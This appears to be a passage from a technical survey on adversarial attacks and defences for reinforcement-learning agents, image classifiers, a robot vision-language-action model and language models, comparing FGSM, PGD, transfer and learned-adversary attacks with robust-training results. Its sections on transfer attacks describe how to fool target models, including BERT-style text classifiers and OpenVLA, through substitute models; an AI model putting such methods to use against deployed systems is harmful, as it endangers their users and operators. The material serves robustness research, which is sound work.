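| Robot | PPO, no attack | PPO, worst attack | SAC, no attack | SAC, worst attack |
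|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,018 | 871 | 3,199 | 2,979 |
| Walker2d | 3,895 | 540 | 5,866 | 337 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,917 | −128 | 10,985 | −51 |
| Ant | 5,628 | −404 | 6,583 | −1,953 |

On Hopper, SAC lost 7 percent of its return and PPO lost 71 percent. On Ant, SAC did worse than PPO. Even random noise cut SAC's return to 996, while PPO kept 5,586. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that rewarding varied actions makes SAC robust on Hopper and Walker2d. Their figures support this for Hopper, but on Walker2d the ordinary SAC agent lost 94 percent of its return. Comparing SAC with PPO is also fair only if both agents receive their readings on the same scale, since otherwise equal attack budgets would not be equally strict.

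### FGSM, PGD and JSMA measured by return

Mohan and colleagues published a broader comparison of attacks in June 2026. They tested DQN, PPO and SAC agents on LunarLander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft using eight readings, and on Highway, a driving task with 25. Besides FGSM and ten-step PGD, they used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes only the most influential readings, two at a time. Each score is the average return over budgets from 0 to 0.05, divided by the return without an attack, so 1 means no loss:

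| Agent | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, LunarLander | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| PPO, LunarLander | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |
| SAC, LunarLander | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
| DQN, Highway | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.001 |
| PPO, Highway | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SAC, Highway | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.003 |

PGD reduced the SAC lander's reward far more than FGSM did, but it reduced the DQN lander's reward slightly less. The DQN result may come from PGD's small steps, which add up to the full budget only if a reading's gradient never changes sign. A more basic reason is that both attacks on the DQN are designed only to change its preferred action, and a better search for such a change won't necessarily find one that reduces reward more.

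PGD's advantage over FGSM in lowering classifiers' accuracy therefore does not reliably extend to lowering agents' return. The attack's objective also matters. On all four robots in the 2021 tests, Robust Sarsa and the learned adversary, which both aim at future reward, did much more damage than the attack that only maximized the change in action. An older attack also aims at future reward but relies on the critic from the agent's own training. It did less damage than all three, so aiming at future reward does not by itself make an attack stronger.

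The SAC lander's loss under PGD also shows that DQNs are not always the most fragile agents. The attack on SAC was more tightly limited, because Mohan and colleagues bounded its perturbations in L2 norm and those against the DQN in L-infinity norm. At the same ε, every perturbation within the L2 limit is also within the L-infinity limit. However, the two agents controlled different versions of the spacecraft. SAC chose continuous engine settings, while the DQN chose from a short list of actions.

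The PPO lander had learned to play poorly, and small perturbations sometimes improved its choices, so its scores above 1 do not mean that it was robust.

### Why some agents lose more than others

An agent's total loss has a simple form. Let V(s) be the return the agent expects from state s when nobody attacks it, and Q(s, a) the return it expects if it takes action a first and then plays undisturbed. If an attack leads the agent through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, where it takes actions a₀, a₁, a₂, the expected loss is the average over attacked episodes of

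Σ γᵗ [ V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Each term is the reward lost to one mistake, assuming the agent plays normally afterwards. The formula helps to separate four explanations for the size of the losses: small gaps between action values, errors that compound, states the agent never saw in training, and tasks in which mistakes matter little.

When two actions have almost the same value, a tiny perturbation can reverse the agent's ranking of them. Such small gaps are common in games where the agent can correct a poor move at the next step. They can explain why an agent is easy to mislead, but each mistake loses little reward, so the total loss is large only if mistakes are frequent. In a game of 1,000 steps without discounting, losing 0.02 points at every step adds up to 20 points, nearly half of Pong's range.

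Small gaps may also help explain Huang and colleagues' result. DQN learns to predict future reward, and its predictions may differ little between actions, while TRPO and A3C directly raise the probability of actions that turned out well. Huang and colleagues did not measure the gaps, so this is a conjecture.

Errors compound when one mistake leads to a state where the next mistake loses more reward. The best evidence for this is the gap between the learned adversary and the maximal action difference attack. Both had the same budget at each step, but Ant's return was 2,631 points lower under the learned adversary. Some of that difference may come from the learned adversary's wider choice of settings. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 bound on the loss also grows steeply with the length of time over which rewards count. Its constant is about 19,800 in the earlier example, where the discount factor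 is 0.99, but only 182 with a factor of 0.9. However, the bound is too loose to show that real losses grow this fast.

An attack can also lower reward by pushing an agent into states it never met in training. SAC's collapse on Ant under random noise fits this explanation, since noise is not aimed at any weakness. But these experiments can't separate the effect of unfamiliar states from that of compounding errors, because the attack never stops. A better test would be to attack an agent for a while, stop, and record whether it recovers. Unfamiliar states are not necessary for failure, since the grid-crossing agent described earlier failed even with an action listed for every square.

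A forgiving task is one of at least three possible explanations for the Highway results. The PPO driver scored exactly 1.000 under every attack, and also when Mohan and colleagues added defenses that altered its readings. An agent that took the same action whatever it observed would produce this result. The SAC driver did use its readings, since averaging the last three cut its score to about 0.54. It can therefore fail on this task, and attack budgets of up to 0.05 may have been too small to make it fail.

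A DQN playing Pong lost every point when it was attacked at every step, even though an agent can recover from an occasional mistake in that game.

### Why adversarial training can stop an agent learning

In adversarial training, an image keeps its correct label whatever the attack does to it. A DQN has no such fixed answer and has to compute its own training target:

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

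Here r is the reward the agent received, s′ is the next screen, and Q is an older copy of the same network. If an attack disturbs the screens during training, the agent plays badly, seldom reaches situations where it could earn reward, and fills its store of past experience with failures. Perturbed screens can also distort the estimates in the target, so the network learns from its own errors. Fischer and colleagues note that the agent may fail to learn the game at all.

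In Zhang and colleagues' 2020 experiments, training under attack lowered some agents' reward without an attack and gave them little or no robustness. A DQN that trained with half its frames under attack scored 10.1 on Pong without an attack, compared with 21 after ordinary training, and still lost every point under PGD. On Road Runner, a similarly trained agent scored 22,944 without an attack and 14 with one. For a PPO agent on Hopper, attacks on half of the training steps reduced the return without an attack from 3,168 to 174, and attacks on every step reduced it to 6.

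Training against a critic attack does not always cause this collapse. Like these PPO agents, a set of agents in the 2021 tests trained against one, but they kept an undisturbed return of 2,755 on Hopper and 5,241 on HalfCheetah. Under the strongest attack their returns fell to 291 and 447, so training against a weak attack gave little protection from stronger ones.

Fischer and colleagues avoided the problem by training two networks. A Q-network learns from unperturbed screens in the usual way. A second network, the student, plays the game and learns to choose the Q-network's preferred action even when PGD has perturbed the screen the student sees. The Q-network's choice works like a fixed label, so the student's training is close to ordinary adversarial training.

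Under four-step PGD, the student scored 15.9 on Pong and 27.9 on Freeway, while an ordinary DQN scored −20.7 and 0. Without an attack, the student scored 16.7 and 29.3, a few points below the DQN. On Bank Heist, its score without an attack was about half the DQN's, but scores on that game varied so much that 15 games are too few for a firm comparison.

### Penalties on changes of action

Zhang and colleagues' 2020 method leaves the agent's training experience undisturbed and adds a penalty to its loss. For a robot, the penalty grows with the largest change in the agent's average action that any allowed perturbation could cause. For a DQN with preferred action a*, it is

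max( largest Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*), −c )

where ŝ is the worst allowed observation, a is any other action and c is a small positive number. The penalty stops falling once a* leads every other action by at least c on every allowed observation. The method finds the worst observation with PGD, or with a mathematical relaxation that bounds the effect of all allowed perturbations together.

With the relaxation, the DQN scored 21 on Pong and about 1,235 on Bank Heist, both with and without an attack. Increasing PGD from 10 to 50 steps did not lower the scores further. This result is consistent with small gaps being a cause of the ordinary DQN's failure, but the penalty also makes the network's output change more smoothly, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the gaps.

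The relaxation can also prove that no allowed perturbation changes the agent's action on a particular screen. On Pong it did so for every screen in the test games, so no attack within the budget could have changed the score in those games. On Road Runner it proved this for only 47.5 percent of actions. The remaining actions may still be robust, and PGD failed to lower the agent's score in that game too.

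### Training against a learned adversary

The penalty protects the network from abrupt changes in output, but it does not teach the agent to avoid risky routes. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the agent and a learned adversary in turns, each against the latest version of the other. They also gave the agent a memory in the form of an LSTM, the recurrent network described earlier, so that it could compare a false observation with previous ones. In each cell below, the first number is the return without an attack and the second is the return under the strongest of six attacks:

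| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| Penalty | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| Learned adversary and memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
| All three | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

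The penalty was much more effective than the learned adversary and memory on Ant, which has 111 inputs, but slightly less effective on Hopper and Walker2d, which have 11 and 17. This suggests that a fragile network is the main problem for agents with many inputs, while a risky policy matters more for agents with few. Combining all three gave the most robust agent on every robot, so the two weaknesses are at least partly separate.

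Memory alone did not help much. An LSTM agent with ordinary training had a return of −513 on Ant and −886 on HalfCheetah under the strongest attack. The agent has to train against an adversary to learn how to use its memory to resist one.

These methods lower the undisturbed return by anywhere from nothing to about half. The penalty slightly raised the undisturbed return on Hopper but cut it by 49 percent on HalfCheetah. Nakanishi and colleagues found a similar spread with SAC. On Walker2d, the penalty raised the worst return from 337 to 5,180 and left the undisturbed return almost unchanged at 5,840. On HalfCheetah, their own method raised the worst return from −51 to 4,647 but lowered the undisturbed return from 10,985 to 6,027.

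Alternating training also takes more training steps, because the adversary needs its own episodes. On HalfCheetah, Nakanishi and colleagues trained PPO agents with alternating training for 10 million steps, compared with 5 million for ordinary PPO. Their own method, which derives the adversary from the agent's critic, needed 1 million steps, the same as ordinary SAC.

### Whether robustness has to cost reward

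In *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (December 2025), Li, Lv and colleagues argued that the trade-off between reward and robustness comes from the training process rather than from a conflict between the two goals. They assume that no allowed perturbation makes a state look like one that calls for a different action. Under this assumption, an agent that takes the best action for the state it sees also takes the best action for the true state, so the same policy is best with and without an attacker.

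Much of the argument depends on the assumption, which excludes cases where reward and robustness do conflict. One is Zhang and colleagues' three-state example, in which the attacker can swap states that need opposite actions. Another is a robot on a narrow bridge that steers the wrong way because it is given a false position.

Even where the assumption holds, training may not find the best policy, because gradient training stops once no small change of weights improves the policy. Training against the strongest adversary lowers the measured return of fragile policies, including those that lie between a poor robust policy and a good one, so the agent can get stuck at the poor one. In a toy problem, about a third of the starting policies got stuck this way.

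Li and colleagues' remedy, BARPO, replaces the strongest adversary with one that maximizes the change in the agent's action probabilities, and mixes in ordinary training. They trained 17 agents with each method and report the median one. The table gives returns without an attack and under the worst of six attacks:

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
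| Strongest adversary | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| BARPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest adversary reduced undisturbed return by 32 to 72 percent. On Ant, the resulting agent lost only about 4 percent of its return under attack, but its undisturbed return was less than a third of the ordinary agent's. BARPO achieved higher returns on all four robots, both undisturbed and under attack, which supports the claim that much of the loss in undisturbed return is avoidable. The BARPO agents still lost 34 to 64 percent of their return under the worst attack, so they are far from the ideal policy in the theory.

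The remaining loss depends on which ordinary agent is the baseline. On HalfCheetah, BARPO's undisturbed return of 4,837 is 4 percent below that of Li and colleagues' own PPO agent. It is 32 percent below the 7,117 that Zhang and colleagues' PPO agent earned in 2021, and less than half of what Nakanishi and colleagues' SAC agent earned.

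## Perturbations made on one model and used against another

An attacker who can't compute a target's gradients can choose or train a substitute model for the same task, such as a public ImageNet classifier. The attacker runs FGSM, PGD or another gradient attack on the substitute, then gives the perturbed input to the target. The basic version of this transfer attack computes the perturbation without querying the target. Its success rate ranges from almost zero to more than 90 percent, depending on the allowed perturbation size, the attack and the substitute.

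### Why a perturbation can work on a second model

Suppose that the attacker uses FGSM on the substitute. The effect on the target depends on how often its own gradient has the same sign as the substitute's. If the target's gradient entries all have size m and the signs agree for a share p of the n inputs, the target's loss rises by about

(2p − 1) · ε · m · n

A direct attack has a p of 1, while two unrelated gradients have a p of about one-half and a gain of about zero. If the signs agree for 55 percent of the inputs, the transferred perturbation has a tenth of the effect of a direct one. In the earlier example of a 224 × 224 image and a budget of one gray level, it would shift the score by 0.15, still about 40 times the typical effect of random noise. At 16 gray levels the shift would be 2.4, more than the 1.52 from a direct attack at one gray level. A large budget can therefore make up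 for a poor match between the two models, as long as the linear approximation roughly holds.

Mądry and colleagues compared the gradients of two ordinary MNIST networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The two networks' gradients for the same image were somewhat correlated, while a single network's gradients for two different images were not.

Models trained on similar data may have similar gradients because they learn the same fragile features, as Ilyas and colleagues argued. Transfer also depends on how each model arranges its features. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proves that two models have the same best attack directions if one model's feature vectors are a rotated copy of the other's, because those directions depend only on the vectors' lengths and the angles between them, which rotation doesn't change. In experiments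 with models that started from different random weights, 98 percent of attacks transferred when correlations across all the features in the data led the models to similar arrangements. The rate was 33 percent when features were correlated only in pairs, and 5 percent when they were uncorrelated.

### One gray level between ViTs and ResNets

Bhojanapalli and colleagues passed PGD perturbations of one gray level between ViTs and ResNets. Among models pre-trained on 300 million images, this cost the target between 0.2 and 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. Two of their four pairs show how different a direct attack is. The figures are accuracies in percent:

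| Target | No attack | Perturbation from the paired model | Perturbation from the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 5.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 82.2 | 79.7 | 8.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | 86.4 | 85.8 | 19.7 |
| ResNet-101, three times as wide | 86.1 | 84.3 | 19.5 |

Robust accuracy depends on the worst perturbation within the budget, and a perturbation made on another model is only one candidate, so weak transfer is not evidence that a model is robust. It does show that an attacker limited to that substitute model, attack and budget would do little harm. Strong transfer is more informative about the target, because a perturbation that fools the target is an adversarial example however the attacker found it.

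FGSM perturbations made on the ResNets lowered these ViTs' accuracy by 0.8 to 1.2 points, compared with 0.2 to 0.6 points for PGD, even though PGD was far more effective against the ResNets themselves. With 1,000 test images, these differences amount to only a few images each, but the same pattern appears at larger perturbation budgets.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues conclude that perturbations do not transfer well between ResNets and ViTs. But they did not test transfer from one ResNet to another or from one ViT to another, so the small perturbation budget may explain the result just as well as the difference in architecture.

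### Larger budgets

Li, Domico and colleagues (2023), in *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains*, raised the perturbation limit to 4/255. They tested a ViT, two ResNets and three models they call hybrids: Swin, DeiT and ConViT, a transformer with a built-in preference for nearby patches. They started with ImageNet-pretrained versions of all six and trained only a new final layer for each of three smaller datasets. They ran ten steps of PGD on images that all six models classified correctly, to exclude errors the models would have made anyway.

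The ViT was the best substitute and the hardest target. On CIFAR-100, its normalized score as a substitute was 0.88, compared with an average of 0.71 for the hybrids and 0.59 for the ResNets. Scores as targets, where higher means more vulnerable, were 0.30 for the ViT, 0.60 for the hybrids and 0.96 for the ResNets. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10 but much weaker on STL-10, whose images come from ImageNet. The study can't show that attention is the cause, because it tested only one pure ViT, which had more parameters than either ResNet.

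*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) found the same imbalance between ViT-B/16 and the CNN Inception-v3. Every attack tested transferred much better from the ViT to the CNN than in the other direction. Gradient similarity alone can't explain this, since the share of matching gradient signs is the same in both directions. The target's sensitivity and how closely the attack fits its perturbation to the substitute also matter.

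Li, Domico and colleagues chose a perturbation budget of 4/255 because many of their models reached a 100 percent transfer rate at 8/255 under the same attack. The larger budget hid most of the differences between architectures.

A budget of 8/255 may not be enough for transfer in other settings. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested more than 100 transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style images at a budget of 16/255. Even at this higher budget, a plain ten-step attack on ResNet-50 fooled the CNN VGG-16 on 36.5 percent of images but a ViT on only 7.5 percent. The higher rates in the 2023 study may reflect its fine-tuned classifiers or its choice of substitutes.

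### Attacks designed to transfer

The attack itself can matter more than the target's architecture. These are some of Wang, Ge and colleagues' success rates in percent, all at 16/255. I-FGSM is PGD without the random start:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM on ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| I-FGSM on ResNet-50 | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
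| I-FGSM with momentum on ResNet-50 | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| The same attack on four CNNs at once | 99.4 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 32.2 | 65.3 |
| OPS on ResNet-50 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 |

I-FGSM is twice as effective as FGSM on ResNet-50 but less effective on every other model. Its extra steps overfit the perturbation to details of ResNet-50's loss that the other models don't share. Momentum reduces this overfitting. Attacking four CNNs together more than doubles the success rate on the two transformers.

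OPS computes gradients on many randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the image, which favors changes that work under varied conditions. It raises the success rate on the ViT from 7.5 to 90.6 percent without a larger perturbation budget or a better-matched substitute, but it needs many more gradient computations. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) alters a generative model's internal representation of the image rather than its pixels. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, it reached an average success rate of 86.5 percent on four transformers.

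Other attacks use a ViT as the substitute and adapt the gradient to its structure. One ignores the part of the gradient that passes through attention and leaves out random patches of the perturbation. It fooled Swin on 64.2 percent of images and ResNet-50 on 47.3 percent. The best of the ten ViT-based attacks, LL2S, reached 92.7 and 76.8 percent. The benchmark has no result for an unadapted attack on the ViT, so it doesn't show how much the adaptations add. All ten attacks fooled VGG-16 more often than PiT, a transformer like the substitute, so belonging to the same family is evidently not the main thing that makes a target easy to fool.

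Transfer is much harder when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. One attack made ResNet-50 give the chosen label for every image, but the ViT gave it for only 0.9 percent. The most successful attack on the ViT in these tests reached 41.5 percent.

Wang, Ge and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success, even those the target model gets wrong without an attack. FGSM, I-FGSM and the momentum attack all had success rates of about 40 percent on an adversarially trained model, probably because it misclassifies nearly that many clean images. The researchers also recommend saving perturbed images in a standard file format before testing them, since a real attacker would usually have to submit such files.

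### Choosing a substitute

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show how much the substitute's training matters. They made perturbations with seven-step PGD at 8/255 on narrow and wide versions of the same ResNet design, then tested them on separately trained wide networks. The figures are the targets' accuracies in percent:

| Substitute | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
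| No attack | 95.2 | 87.3 |
| Ordinary, narrow | 10.9 | 86.4 |
| Ordinary, wide | 0.0 | 86.0 |
| Adversarially trained, narrow | 79.1 | 72.1 |
| Adversarially trained, wide | 79.7 | 64.2 |
| The target itself | 4.1 | 50.0 |

Perturbations made on an ordinary network barely lowered the robust target's accuracy, while those made on an independently trained copy of the target lowered it by 23 points. A tester who used only the ordinary network would have estimated the target's robust accuracy at 86.0 percent, when it was 50.0 percent or less. The loss function also matters. Perturbations computed on the independent copy with the Carlini–Wagner loss left 78.7 percent accuracy, while a direct attack with the same loss left 46.8 percent.

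Against the ordinary target, the transferred attack did slightly better than the direct one (0.0 compared with 4.1 percent), so the direct attack had missed some adversarial examples.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, ran a similar comparison on ImageNet with several architectures. They made perturbations on small versions of three CNNs and a ViT, and applied them to eight larger models. Each model had an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The attack combined momentum with gradients averaged over darker copies of the image, at a budget of 16/255. Average accuracies in percent were:

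| Substitutes | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3 | 64.3 |
| Ordinary | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6 | 13.2 |

Both studies found that robust substitutes work much better than ordinary ones against a robust target. They disagree about ordinary targets, against which Mądry and colleagues' robust substitutes did far worse than their ordinary ones. One likely reason is that Mądry and colleagues' ordinary substitutes had the same basic design as the target. In Awad and colleagues' tests, too, ordinary substitutes did better against targets with similar designs. Perturbations made on an ordinary DenseNet-121 cut the larger DenseNet-201's accuracy to 8.5 percent, compared with 12.0 percent for the robust version. Against an ordinary ViT-B/16, the robust DenseNet did better, cutting accuracy to 34.6 percent, compared with 53.1 percent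 for the ordinary one.

The perturbation budgets also differ. Mądry and colleagues trained and attacked at 8/255, while Awad and colleagues trained their robust models at 2/255 and attacked them at 16/255, eight times the training budget. The low accuracies of these models therefore don't show that adversarial training fails against perturbations within the training budget.

Awad and colleagues suggest that robust models rely on similar visible features. In one example, the robust DenseNet's prediction depended on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary version depended more on feather texture and background. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) supports the idea by comparing which parts of an image models are sensitive to. The similarity was near zero for any pair that included an ordinary classifier, but positive between robust classifiers, even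 those with different architectures. Plain PGD transferred between robust classifiers about as well as OPS did.

The similarities that help a perturbation transfer between two models depend partly on the attack. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), a shared network design mattered more for one attack, while shared pre-training and training data mattered more for another.

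In a test on the robot controller OpenVLA, attacks transferred best from the model it was built from. OpenVLA turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions, and its developers built it from a vision-language model called Prismatic. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) optimized visible patches on several substitute models and tested them on OpenVLA, which completed 68.8 percent of its tasks without an attack. The best patch from Prismatic lowered this to 33.2 percent, and the best from LLaVA, a partly related model, lowered it to 43.8 percent. A random patch lowered it to 49.0 percent, so only the further drops of about 16 and 5 points come from transfer. Patches from a model with neither the same language model nor the same image encoder did little better than random ones. The patches are large local changes, so the results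 may not hold for small perturbations of every pixel.

### Transfer between game-playing agents

In tests on four Atari games, Huang and colleagues found that FGSM perturbations made on one agent also lowered the return of others trained on the same game. Such agents might be expected to share fewer weaknesses than two classifiers trained on the same photographs, because each agent's actions affect which screens it trains on. Perturbations made on the attacked policy itself lowered the return most, followed by those from another policy trained with the same algorithm, then those from a policy trained with a different algorithm. Even the last kind lowered the return substantially in most games, especially at larger budgets.

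The agents shared a network design, so this ordering shows the effect of the training algorithm and random initialization, not architecture. There was only one A3C agent for Seaquest, so no other A3C agent could serve as its substitute.

L1 attacks were an exception. For most combinations of game and algorithm, perturbations made on an agent trained with a different algorithm were nearly as harmful as those made on the attacked agent itself. A possible explanation, which Huang and colleagues did not test, is that any agent that has learned to follow the ball in Pong might react to the false ball that an L1 attack drew, whatever algorithm trained it.

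### Transfer between language models

GBDA, the attack that optimizes a probability for every possible token, produces a whole distribution of texts instead of a single one. Guo and colleagues used this to attack other models. They optimized the probabilities on GPT-2, then drew up to 1,000 texts and submitted each to the target until one changed its answer. The attacker needs to see only the target's label, but does have to query it. On matched MNLI, the results were as follows, with the figure for attacks on the hypothesis first and the one for attacks on the premise second:

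| Target | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.6 | 2.3 / 10.8 | 37 / 133 |
| RoBERTa | 88.1 | 4.1 / 15.1 | 63 / 179 |
| XLNet | 87.2 | 3.9 / 13.7 | 56 / 162 |

If the averages include inputs on which all 1,000 tries failed, those inputs account for most of the queries. For BERT, they are 2.3 percent of inputs and would contribute 23 of the 37 queries in the average. Without them, the other inputs would average roughly 14 to 33 tries across the three targets. One text from GPT-2 would then often fail against another model, but a few dozen would usually include one that worked. An image attacker who submits a single perturbed picture cannot retry, so these rates are not comparable with those for images.

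Looser limits on perturbations help them transfer between models in text, as they do in images. Guo and colleagues found that, on news stories, a weaker penalty for changes in meaning let the attack fool other models with fewer queries. Some of that gain may not come from weaknesses the models share, because a weaker penalty can allow edits that change the correct label, and any accurate model should then change its answer.
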